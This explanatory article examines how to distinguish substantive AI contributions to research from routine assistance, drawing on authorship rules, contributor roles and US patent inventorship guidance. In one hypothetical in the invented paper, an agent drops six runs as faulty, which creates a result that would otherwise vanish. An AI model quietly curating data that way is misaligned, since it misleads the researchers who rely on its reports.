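# Telling substantive contribution from routine assistance in AI research and writing

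## What it means to say that an AI did part of the work

Researchers now use artificial intelligence at almost every stage of writing papers and software. They and their employers tend to sum up its part in phrases such as the AI "wrote 80% of the code", "solved the problem" or "did the research". Such phrases can refer to anything from the central idea to the typing. At one end of this range is a substantive contribution, a part of the work that settles what the result is or whether it succeeds, such as the question, the key idea, the decisive step in a proof or the interpretation of the data. At the other end is routine assistance, which carries out decisions that somebody has already made, such as formatting a manuscript, correcting its English, writing standard code or running an experiment to a given specification.

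### An invented paper

The paper in this example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes if it rereads its answer before submitting it. (A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) She gives the job to an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is usually a language model with access to programs that let it write files, run code and read the output. The agent takes 500 questions from a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing AI systems. It writes the code, runs the experiments and reports that rereading raises the share of correct answers from 61% to 70%.

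The researcher is not yet convinced that rereading itself helps, because a model that rereads also produces more text before its final answer, and the extra text alone might help. She asks for a control experiment in which the model copies out an unrelated passage of the same length and then gets the same chance to change its answer. Accuracy stays at 61%, so she now has a result she can publish.

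She spent 30 hours on the project. Her laboratory later merged 600 lines of the project's code into its codebase, the shared code that its members build on. How much of the paper did the AI do?

| What one counts | Figure for the AI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the final text | 70% | 4,900 of 7,000 |
| Lines of code | 90% | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Lines of merged code | 75% | 450 of 600 |
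| Experiments run | 100% | 24 of 24 |
| Hours saved | 50% or 80% | 30 hours spent, against 60 or 150 without the AI |
| Ideas that settled the result | 0% | 0 of 2 (the question and the control) |
| Responsibility for errors | 0% | the researcher answers for all of it |

These figures are all correct. The control experiment takes up 40 words of the text and 12 lines of the code, well under 1% of either, and the AI typed all 12 lines. Anyone who counts lines will credit the AI with the control experiment, which was the human's best idea. The AI's share of merged code is lower than its share of all code because most of its lines made plots that were needed only once.

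The hours an AI saved can be measured against the time the same paper would have taken the researcher alone, or against the time she would actually have spent alone. The same paper, with its 24 experiments, would have taken her 150 hours without the AI. On her own, though, she would have run three experiments and stopped at 60 hours. She spent 30 hours with the AI, so it saved her 120 hours by the first measure and 30 hours, or half her time, by the second.

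The AI's count of zero ideas is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on what counts as an idea. The agent chose the exact wording of the instruction to reread. If a different wording would have produced no gain, that choice also counts as an idea, and the AI contributed one of the three.

### More of what?

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about human co-authors. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose that A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, B put in most of the hours, on chores anyone could have done, such as the bibliography, and C wrote most of the words. They respond to the question of who contributed more by asking "more what?" B and C may owe A the most gratitude and still think that A should do the rewriting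 because A has done so little.

Asking how much each person *caused* the paper doesn't give a single measure either, because a cause can matter in two ways. The outcome may have needed it (necessity), or it may have come close to producing the outcome by itself (sufficiency). In a forest fire, oxygen scores high on necessity and lightning on sufficiency. Baron and colleagues rank A higher on necessity and B, perhaps, higher on sufficiency.

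Adding up the components does not help either, because of a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. Each measure of contribution ranks the contributors, much as a voter ranks candidates. A fair method of combining these rankings should work for any set of individual rankings, and it should put x ahead of y whenever every measure does. Whether x beats y should depend only on how the measures compare those two, and no single measure should always determine the result. Arrow showed that no method meets all these conditions when there are three or more things to rank. For example, suppose three contributors rank A, B, C by ideas, B, C, A by hours, and C, A, B by words. A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so going by the majority of measures gives no consistent overall ranking.

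The invented paper has only two contributors, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. One could simply count the measures on which each contributor leads. Without hours saved, which compares the researcher with herself, the AI leads on four measures and the researcher on two. If merged code and experiments run are also excluded because they largely repeat the count of lines, the two are tied, so the result depends on how finely someone divided the list of measures.

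Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, think that Baron and colleagues give up too much. People grade causes all the time, and scientists who face a hundred contributing factors need to know which ones contributed most. A measure can serve that purpose without being the only possible one. They seem to be right, but they also accept that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility, and their reply offers no way to reduce 70%, 90% and zero to one number. On either view, the reader of a claim about AI still has to ask what the figure measures.

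The problem with weighing each contribution by how hard it would have been to replace is that this depends on who else was available and what anyone asked them. The researcher in the invented paper never asked the agent to suggest a control, and it might well have proposed the same one. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an account of a physicist supervising a coding agent, argues for judging contributions by replaceability rather than by any measure of volume. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a related condition for giving an AI scientific credit, that the discovery would probably not have happened without its contribution.

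A step can be both decisive and replaceable. In *The QMA Singularity*, a 2025 blog post on a result in quantum complexity theory, Scott Aaronson reported that a key technical step in the main proof came from OpenAI's GPT-5. He was also fairly sure that he and his co-author would have found a way through themselves within a week or two. Judged by replaceability, GPT-5 saved them some days, even though the main argument depends on the step it supplied.

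### Routine, easy and dispensable

Calling work "routine" should not imply a judgement of its worth. The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, uses the word for tasks that follow an exhaustive set of rules, however dull or demanding they are. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is routine in this sense, even though most people would get it wrong. Tidying a cupboard is easy but not routine, because nobody has the rules for it. Whether research assistance is routine depends on something slightly different, namely whether somebody has already made the decisions, but this also implies nothing about effort or value.

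Routine work can be indispensable. Autor mentions the punch-card machines at Los Alamos that calculated the physics of explosions for the first nuclear weapons. People whose job title was "computer" had often done such calculations by hand. They followed a procedure that left them little to decide, but the project could not have gone ahead without the numbers. In the invented paper, too, the result could not exist without the agent's 24 runs.

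Those runs need not count as a substantive contribution, even though their outcome settled whether rereading helps. The outcome depended on how the model behaved under conditions that the researcher had fixed, and any competent person or program running the same experiments would have found the same thing. The case changes if the agent starts making choices of its own. Suppose that it drops six runs as faulty, and that the gain disappears when those six are included. Dropping them decided the result, even though it took one line of code and looked like routine cleanup.

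A contribution can also be very easy and still settle the whole problem. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because every domino covers one white square and one black, and the missing corners have the same colour. A child can check this argument, but thinking of it is harder. A computer could also settle the problem by working through the possible placements, which would be long but wholly routine. In *Opinion 82*, Zeilberger (2007) holds that a good lemma, a small statement proved on the way to a larger one, can be trivial to prove once somebody has stated it and still be worth more than the deepest theorems.

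In his 2014 paper, Autor listed writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis among the tasks that people perform without knowing the rules, and which programmers therefore could not hand to a machine. Language models now do both, and nobody had to write the rules down. The fact that a computer had done a piece of work was good evidence in 2014 that the work was routine, but it no longer is.

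### The separate questions

If the invented paper turns out to be wrong, the researcher has to answer for it. Accountability means being answerable for the accuracy and integrity of a published work, and scientific journals rely heavily on it in their authorship criteria. The person who is accountable need not have supplied the ideas. The AI statement in *No Size-Preserving Amplification with Quantum Advice* (2026) credits AI tools with proposing one of the paper's main constructions, while the human authors take responsibility for every statement and proof. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a less comfortable case in peer review, where a person answers for a judgement that is not clearly their own. The paper calls this "responsibility without ownership".

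Who conceived the work and who worded it are two further questions. Conception means forming a definite idea of the complete thing that one sets out to make or show, as distinct from carrying it out. The difference matters particularly in patent law. In the invented paper, the AI worded most of the argument but did not come up with its turning point. The roles can also be reversed. In *QMA has perfect completeness* (2026), a generative AI system proposed the core argument behind the main theorem after the human authors had prompted it.

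For cases like that one, *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for work in information theory, recommends naming the particular lemma, construction or counterexample that the AI supplied, since the labels "human-proved" and "AI-proved" both omit this detail. Checking an AI's lemma does not make the checker its source, whether the checker is a human or a machine. Lean, for example, is a widely used proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, but this does not show whether the AI or the human thought of it, whether the result is novel, meaning absent from earlier literature, or how significant it is to the field.

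Other questions are about quantity. One is how much the AI produced, which for software is usually measured by the AI code share, the fraction of some stated body of code that people attribute to an AI. Another is how the outcome differs from what would have happened without the AI. This difference is called uplift, and the two baselines for hours saved have already shown how hard it is to measure.

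An AI's success rate depends on how large a unit of work is counted. If the unit is one experiment, the agent succeeded in all 24. If the unit is the whole paper and only unaided success counts, the agent failed its only attempt, because without help it would have reported a gain with no control to support it. This problem of task size also affects the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

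Counting interventions, the occasions on which a human corrects, redirects or takes over from a working AI, can understate the human contribution. The invented project had only one intervention after the agent started. That count alone would suggest nearly complete autonomy, which is how far an AI works without human ideas, corrections or choices. The one intervention was the control, and it came from the researcher's refusal to trust a number that looked good. That refusal took research judgement, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve effort or trust.

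### Who needs the answers

Journals need to tell substantive AI contributions from routine assistance to decide who can be listed as an author and what authors must disclose. Editorial bodies have ruled that an AI cannot be an author because nobody can hold it accountable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds this rule defensible, but points out that it doesn't describe what the humans contributed when a machine has written much of the manuscript.

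Employers mostly talk about code. Michigan Public (2025) collected predictions by technology executives. One of them, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the invented paper, an AI wrote that share of the code but supplied neither of the paper's two ideas.

Forecasters extend such measurements into the future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long projects in AI research by mid-2028. Such a date depends on what the underlying tests counted as a task and as a success.

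AI developers have the most immediate use for the answers, since they have to judge how far their own research now runs without people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and test work on ideas much less. Their design stage includes writing and debugging an experiment's code, so it would not separate the researcher's control from the agent's 1,800 lines. They do not expect any single metric to suffice, and suggest reading several together. For example, they would take it as a serious warning if a company relied on AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in the AI's output.

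## Authorship rules in science: contribution and accountability

The byline of a scientific paper, the list of names under its title, gives credit for the work and tells readers who answers for it. In medicine, the best-known rules about who belongs there come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

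1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approving the version that goes to publication;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that somebody properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

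Anyone who does not meet every authorship criterion belongs in the acknowledgements. No one qualifies as an author solely by raising funds or by providing general supervision of a research group, administrative support, writing assistance, technical editing, language editing or proofreading.

Much of that list is routine assistance, but the criteria do not clearly separate routine from substantive work. The first criterion offers alternatives, so a person who only gathered data can meet it without contributing any of the ideas. (Patent law is stricter and counts only the people who conceived the invention.) ICMJE also gives "collected data" as a sample phrase for an acknowledgement. The same work can therefore lead to authorship or only an acknowledgement, depending on whether it was "substantial", a word ICMJE does not define. ICMJE concedes that published statements of who did what leave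 open the "quantity and quality of contribution" that authorship requires. It offers the four criteria as the remedy, but the first criterion leaves the same question open because "substantial" is undefined.

In the invented paper about rereading, the agent ran all 24 experiments and wrote 70% of the words. On a plain reading, the agent meets the first two authorship criteria, even though it supplied neither of the ideas that settled the result. Only the approval and accountability criteria exclude it from authorship.

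### The argument from accountability

ICMJE does not accept chatbots as authors, on the grounds that they cannot take responsibility for whether a work is accurate, honest and original. In January 2026, the committee added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* keeps the ban on AI authors and makes humans responsible for checking whatever an AI produces, including its use of other people's work. Authors, reviewers and editors should all disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. None of them should upload a manuscript to an AI system that might not keep it confidential, unless the authors have agreed.

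The older guidance on authorship also covers where to disclose help. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, while help with data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods section. Neither section is a good fit for disclosing that an AI suggested the hypothesis or the proof strategy.

The argument against AI authors is that every author must be accountable for the work, and no AI can be. The argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on how much the AI contributed, so it applies equally to a spelling checker and to a system that came up with every idea. A byline that lists only humans is therefore no evidence that humans had the ideas.

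Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second premise. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend it by distinguishing causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is to blame. To be responsible, one must also be a moral agent, which in their view requires understanding one's duties and having an inner motivation to act on them. They find too little evidence that current AI systems have either, but acknowledge that this is controversial. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* describes the range of opinion, from philosophers who hold that a language model cannot make a genuine commitment to those who would count any interactive, autonomous and adaptable system as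 an agent.

A journal hardly needs to settle that. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives more practical reasons. An AI cannot sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation or suffer professional sanctions for fabrication. These obstacles come partly from law and custom. If a country made AI systems legally liable, much as countries did with corporations, some of the obstacles would disappear, but the systems would contribute no more than before. Resnik and colleagues reply that legal status would not make an AI morally responsible. They may well be right, but that dispute concerns responsibility rather than contribution.

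Mathematicians working with Google DeepMind have applied the principle to work in which AI's contribution was very large. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a system that drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Humans wrote the final versions of the resulting papers from Aletheia's output and listed only humans as authors, "even when AI contributions reach a level that would traditionally merit co-authorship". Their main reason is that an author answers for everything in a paper, including proper credit to earlier work, which no formal proof checker can guarantee.

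Two of these papers show how much such a byline leaves out. One calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in it without human intervention, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had left the question open. The other concerns particles that repel their neighbours. Aletheia proposed the overall strategy, and the two human authors turned it into a rigorous proof, in places keeping only Aletheia's statements and proving them independently. A reader who saw only the bylines could not tell the two cases apart, or tell either from a paper written without AI. Feng and colleagues grade the AI's share in a separate table. In a similar case from physics, according to a column in the Morning Star, a paper on gluons, a type of subatomic particle, omits ChatGPT from its byline, although its authors publicly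 credit ChatGPT with the key breakthrough.

### Fourteen kinds of work

Many journals now publish a statement of each author's contributions, often using the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. *CRediT role descriptors*, published by NISO, the American standards body that maintains the list, define 14 roles, each a kind of work, and warn that CRediT is "not designed to determine authorship". Some journals also let authors state whether they led or supported in a role. This compares people who did the same kind of work, but it doesn't show whether, for example, the software mattered more than the methodology.

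Four of the roles are mostly conceptual: conceptualisation, methodology, supervision, and reviewing and editing the text. The other ten are mostly executive, meaning they carry out a plan: data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation (including performing the experiments), project administration, resources, software, validation, visualisation and writing the original draft. This sorting is rough, and several roles include work that belongs in the other group.

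| Role | Sorted as | Work that breaks the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Conceptual | Proposing to repeat a known test on a newer model |
| Supervision | Conceptual | Holding weekly meetings to check that work is on schedule |
| Formal analysis | Executive | Finding the lemma on which a whole proof depends |
| Data curation | Executive | Dropping six runs whose removal creates the result |
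| Software | Executive | Inventing the algorithm that the paper is about |
| Original draft | Executive | Discovering, while writing, what the argument has to be |

Formal analysis is the most awkward role to apply to claims about AI. NISO defines it as applying "statistical, mathematical, computational, or other formal techniques" to study data. It therefore covers a routine significance test, but it is also the nearest role for the decisive step of a proof. Interpretation has no role of its own, although it appears explicitly in ICMJE's first criterion.

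Counting roles does not identify substantive contributions either. In the invented paper, the agent could claim five roles (software, investigation, formal analysis, visualisation and the original draft) and the researcher four. Her control experiment would count only as "methodology", as would choosing a benchmark.

### How people follow the rules

People break authorship rules by listing honorary authors, who have not contributed enough to be on the byline. They also break them through ghost authorship, which *Project Rachel* (2025) describes as leaving someone with significant involvement unacknowledged.

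Estimates of how common honorary authorship is depend heavily on how the question is worded. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, combined 19 surveys in which researchers answered questions about one of their own papers. When respondents were asked whether any co-author had contributed too little, with no criteria mentioned, 26% said yes (6 surveys, 2,758 respondents). When the question referred to the ICMJE criteria, 18% said yes (11 surveys, 4,272 respondents). When respondents were asked whether any co-author had only done tasks from a list, such as obtaining funding, recruiting patients or approving the manuscript, 51% said yes (15 surveys, 5,111 respondents). This last question did not require them to judge whether the contribution was sufficient.

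The three figures come from different but overlapping groups of surveys, so they are not a controlled comparison. Most response rates were below 50%, and the review rated its confidence in every result as low or critically low. Still, the gap between 18% and 51% is large and suggests that many researchers know what their co-authors did and do not regard it as breaking the rules. Because "substantial" is undefined, they can read the first criterion generously.

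Some departments list their head as a co-author by custom. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent*, which pooled ten surveys, found that 20% of health researchers reported this practice and 52% thought it was rarely or never justified. Hurshman et al. (2025) compare people who have an AI write their papers to senior authors. They conclude that either this use of AI is legitimate or the criteria for authorship need fundamental revision. ICMJE's second criterion already allows an author to review a draft instead of writing one.

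Contribution statements give a much lower figure. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Beyond Authorship*, examined the declared roles in 81,823 papers that *PLOS ONE* published between January 2018 and June 2023. They decided that funding acquisition, project administration, resources and supervision do not earn authorship on their own. By that test, 9.14% of the papers had at least one inappropriate author, and 2.56% of all author entries were inappropriate, more than 14,000 people. The test was lenient because they assumed approval and accountability and accepted a single qualifying role, however small the work. They also relied on what authors had told the journal, and authors have good reason to claim a role that qualifies.

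Records of who actually did the work are harder to adjust afterwards. Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, linked 138,596 papers to the public repositories that hold their code, and trained a model to match authors with the accounts that had contributed to it. In the filtered set they analysed, 6,529 papers, or 28.6%, had at least one code contributor who was not an author. That is an upper estimate of ghost authorship. In testing, the model missed about one true match in twenty, so some of these strangers are authors under unfamiliar usernames, and others may have fixed a single line. Coding also seems to bring little credit to the people who do get onto the byline. The more often authors contributed code, the lower their h-index tended to be, even among people with similar numbers of publications. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their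 papers have at least 20 citations each.)

The order of names is an older signal of who contributed most. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) tested it in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* by using macros to estimate who wrote what. Macros are shorthand commands that many scientists define for themselves in the typesetting language LaTeX and reuse for years, unintentionally leaving a trace of their writing. If a macro in a joint paper also appears in one author's earlier work, the method credits that author. In one paper from 2012, 40 macros matched the habits of one author, Lindner, and 8 matched those of a co-author, Huber, so the method credited Lindner with five-sixths of the writing and Huber with one-sixth.

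Across 411,808 papers, the estimated contribution generally fell from the first author onwards, although in large teams the last author contributed more than the middle authors. It fell steeply in computer science but hardly fell in economics, where authors are commonly listed alphabetically. First authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion.

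Yang and colleagues checked their estimates against about 1,270 statements by authors themselves. The statements confirmed 88% of the writers the method identified, but the method found only 69% of those who reported writing. It probably misses junior people most often, because they have few earlier papers to match. A second check, against the editing histories of two papers, gave a moderate correlation of 0.50. The pattern across sections fits the common view that senior researchers supply the ideas and junior ones carry them out. But macros only show whose notation is on the page, and the person who typed the introduction may not have thought of the question.

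### The technician behind the surgeon

Long before AI, some people did decisive laboratory work but did not appear on the paper. In the 1940s, Vivien Thomas was a technician in the surgeon Alfred Blalock's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The cardiologist Helen Taussig had suggested that surgeons might help "blue babies", children whose heart defects deprive them of oxygen, by sending more blood to their lungs. Thomas worked out how to do this through experiments on dogs and adapted the instruments. When Blalock first performed the operation on a child, in 1944, Thomas stood behind him and advised him. The 1945 paper that announced the operation listed only Blalock and Taussig as authors.

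Thomas made many of the decisions on which the operation depended, though his job was officially to carry out other people's. He would easily meet ICMJE's first criterion today, and nobody doubts that he could have answered for his part of the work. His status as a Black man without a degree in a segregated hospital kept him off the byline.

Later rules address this kind of exclusion. ICMJE requires that everyone who meets the first criterion get the chance to review, draft and approve the manuscript, because a team could otherwise disqualify a colleague by never sending them the draft. It also warns editors about papers that use data from poorer countries but leave out the local researchers. An acknowledgement in place of authorship would not have been adequate for Thomas. *Dissecting the gender divide* (2025), which compares authors with people named only in the acknowledgements, notes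 that acknowledged roles do not typically include conceptualisation.

Leaving an AI's contribution out of a paper gives readers the wrong history of the result, as leaving out Thomas's did. His colleagues could have corrected this by adding his name, because he could accept both the credit and the responsibility. Listing an AI as an author would also correct the history, but nobody could hold that author accountable.

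### Should an AI be an author?

Levy (2025), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, disputes the first premise of the accountability argument. He grants that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but argues that many human co-authors cannot either. In large medical studies, one specialist may understand the data analysis but know little about the hypothesis, while another runs a single site of a trial. Sometimes nobody, including the lead author, can vouch for the whole paper.

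In his view, that leaves three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement and give authorship for a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AIs may already deserve it. They could enforce the present rules strictly, which would disqualify many human authors and leave some papers with no author. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own part, which would keep most human authors and still exclude AI.

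Levy dismisses one possible defence of ICMJE too quickly. Read literally, the fourth criterion requires an author to promise to see that questions get investigated, not to be able to explain every part of the paper. Levy finds this reading too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the science could make the same promise. But the coordinator would fail the first criterion, and an author has to meet all four. On this reading, the specialist at one trial site can be an author in good conscience, but an AI still cannot, because nobody could hold it to the promise.

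Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, develops the option of local accountability, under which contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim in their own part, though they need not have been able to produce it unaided. He distinguishes routine delegation to an AI from what he calls cognitive delegation, in which its output becomes a basis for choosing a hypothesis, a method or an interpretation. Asking for a list of possible references is routine if the author then assesses every source and does not treat the list as complete. The same request to the same tool becomes cognitive delegation if the author uses the list to determine which sources count.

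Mirończuk also holds that an AI could never pass his test, because it cannot understand or defend a claim. This argument is weaker than the one from accountability, because an AI that answers every objection to its own proof does, at least outwardly, what the test requires.

Critics of the present rules also raise what Resnik and colleagues call the "no eligible authors" problem. If an AI does nearly all the work and a human merely reads the draft, the human has not earned authorship and the AI cannot have it. Resnik and colleagues suggest that humans take a larger part from the beginning or, failing that, add something afterwards, such as auditing the data or repeating an experiment. This would keep bylines accurate, but people might do unnecessary work just to qualify, which would make them little different from honorary authors. The situation is probably rare for now, because posing the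 question can count as conception, and humans chose the research problem even for the eigenweights paper.

The more promising proposals leave the byline unchanged and record the AI's contribution elsewhere. Caparelli Piochi argues that banning AI authors without offering other credit tempts researchers to hide the AI's work and claim it as their own. For the most autonomous work, he would require an AI contributor section and a statement in which named humans accept responsibility. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a similar machine contribution statement, with roles including conceptualisation and hypothesis generation. *AICID* (2026) recommends a permanent identifier for each AI author, linked to the person who operates it, because databases cannot currently distinguish an AI's papers from a human's.

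Resnik and colleagues firmly oppose AI authorship but would also accept tracking numbers, which they compare to the serial numbers on electron microscopes. They want authors to disclose precisely what the AI contributed, including whether it designed an experiment or only ran it. In practice, the two sides are close and differ mainly over whether the entry credits a contributor or describes a piece of equipment. Either way, readers can use the entry to trace where an idea came from.

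The bigger obstacle is that researchers seldom disclose their use of AI. Mirończuk cites a 2026 study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the full texts examined that were published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, though statistical signs in the texts suggested far wider use. A new section for AI contributors would depend on the same researchers to fill it in.

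Journals are still revising their rules. PLOS Medicine (2026) announced an update in December, and BJPS (2026), the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, expects to change the AI policy it issued in October as the discipline's opinion settles. The BJPS policy deliberately errs on the side of restriction. Part of its justification is that philosophy is a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths. That reason would still apply even if an AI could be held to account. It also makes the size of the AI's contribution matter in a way that the accountability argument does not, because an author who takes the central argument from an AI has skipped some of the thinking that the journal exists to encourage.

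## Conception and execution in patent and copyright law

American patent law is more exact than the journals about who contributed what, because an owner can lose a patent that names the wrong inventors. Only conception makes someone an inventor, so judges have had to define it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's current *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses the courts' definition of conception as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Patent lawyers call execution "reduction to practice", which usually means building the invention and showing that it works.

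To conceive an invention, the inventor needs a particular solution rather than a general goal or research plan. The solution must be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment, but the inventor does not need to know that it will work. In the 1980s, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with a compound called AZT. They sent it to the US National Institutes of Health, where two researchers showed that it worked against the virus in human cells. Most scientists would call that experiment the discovery. In 1994, however, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the two researchers were not co-inventors on most of the disputed patents, because the company had the complete idea before the results came in and the experiment was therefore part of execution.

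Courts make an exception for fields with unpredictable results, such as much of chemistry. An inventor in these fields may have no definite idea of a compound until somebody has made it, so conception and reduction to practice happen together.

### The three Pannu factors

To decide whether someone is a joint inventor, courts apply three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). A person who fails any of them does not qualify.

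First, the person must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. Despite this wording, a contribution to reduction to practice counts only in the unpredictable fields just mentioned, and building what somebody else conceived is never enough.

Second, the contribution must be "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention. In a 2023 case about precooked bacon, a man said he had suggested preheating the meat in an infrared oven. The Federal Circuit held that he was not an inventor, noting that the patent's description mentioned infrared only once, as an alternative to a microwave oven, and that infrared appeared in only one claim (claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent covers). The court judged quality partly by counting mentions, and by that measure the 40-word control experiment in the invented paper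 might not have qualified.

Third, the person must do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors. Someone who spends a month teaching an inventor textbook chemistry is not a joint inventor, even if the invention would have been impossible without the lessons. Much of the help researchers get from language models is of this kind.

### What changed in November 2025

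In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on two patent applications. The court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

The USPTO first answered that question in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), which applied the Pannu factors even to one person working alone with an AI and required that person to contribute significantly to every claim. The office acknowledged that an AI "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship".

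In November 2025 the office rescinded all of this. It reasoned that the Pannu factors are for determining who is a joint inventor, and that an AI can't be one because it isn't a person. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, even if they "generate ideas". Under the current rule, if one person used an AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary definition. If several people did, examiners still apply the Pannu factors, but only among the people.

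Rich and Borella (2025), who are patent lawyers, see a change in emphasis but not in law. Both documents rest on the same court decisions, but the office's new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. As written, though, the new test could be harder to pass. A sole human inventor used to have to contribute significantly to the conception, and now seems to have to do all of it. How much harder this is depends on whether an AI's idea becomes the human's own once she has understood and adopted it. The office suggests that it does by citing old decisions that let inventors use the "services, ideas, and aid of others", but does not say so explicitly.

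The courts don't have to follow the patent office. As of November 2026, judges had not taken a position on the tool approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

### Two hundred molecules

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a certain enzyme. She gives an AI only this goal, and it proposes 200 molecules. She picks the one it ranks highest, makes it by a standard method and finds that it works. Who conceived the drug? The USPTO evidently had similar cases in mind. According to WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the office published a worked example about a cancer drug alongside its first guidance.

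The chemist supplied a goal, which isn't conception, and a synthesis, which is reduction to practice. Under the 2024 guidance she would probably not have been an inventor, because recognising the value of an AI's output was not necessarily enough, particularly if anyone in the field could have recognised it. The AI produced the structure, but an AI cannot legally be named as an inventor. The molecule would then have had no inventor, and nobody could have patented it.

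Under the present guidance, her lawyer could more easily argue that she had a definite idea of the complete molecule from the moment she chose it, and that it doesn't matter if the idea came from a tool. The office presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, so it might well grant the patent. A competitor would then argue in court that she had only read the idea and hadn't formed it herself.

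The competitor seems to have the better argument. In a 2018 case, a man named VerHoef had trouble connecting a dog harness to the dog's toes, and a vet named Lamb suggested how to do it. VerHoef applied for the patent as sole inventor and lost, because Lamb's solution was a significant contribution. If VerHoef had asked a chatbot instead, there would have been no other person to name, but he would have contributed just as much himself, so it would be odd to say he had conceived more of the harness.

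Small changes to the chemist's story change the answer. No court has ruled on these versions, so the answers below are interpretations of the two sets of guidance and the cases they cite.

| Change to the story | Who conceived what |
|---|---|
| She specifies the core of the molecule and the groups to attach, and the AI lists the combinations | Probably the chemist, the molecule |
| She redesigns the AI's molecule so that it lasts longer in the blood | The chemist, the new molecule |
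| She devises a new method of making the AI's molecule | The chemist, the method but not the molecule |
| Nobody could have predicted which molecule would work, and her experiments find it | Possibly the chemist, the molecule |
| An engineer trained the AI specifically to find molecules that block this enzyme | Possibly the engineer, the molecule |
| Her employer owns the AI and oversees its use | Not the employer |

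According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody distinguishes between prompts in a similar way. If a person gives an AI the genetic data of particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions, the AI is carrying out instructions. If the prompt merely asks for every possible therapy, the person has to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

The version with unpredictable molecules has a precedent, which the USPTO cited in 2024. The scientist Freeman used an automated search tool to identify a protein sequence in a database, then showed by experiment that several types of tumour carry the protein. In 2020 the Federal Circuit held that this work made him a joint inventor of a cancer treatment, although the idea of the treatment was not his. The AZT researchers had also run a decisive experiment, but they were testing an idea that was already complete. Whether an experiment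 counts as execution therefore depends on whether someone already had the complete idea when it began.

### Copyright protects the wording

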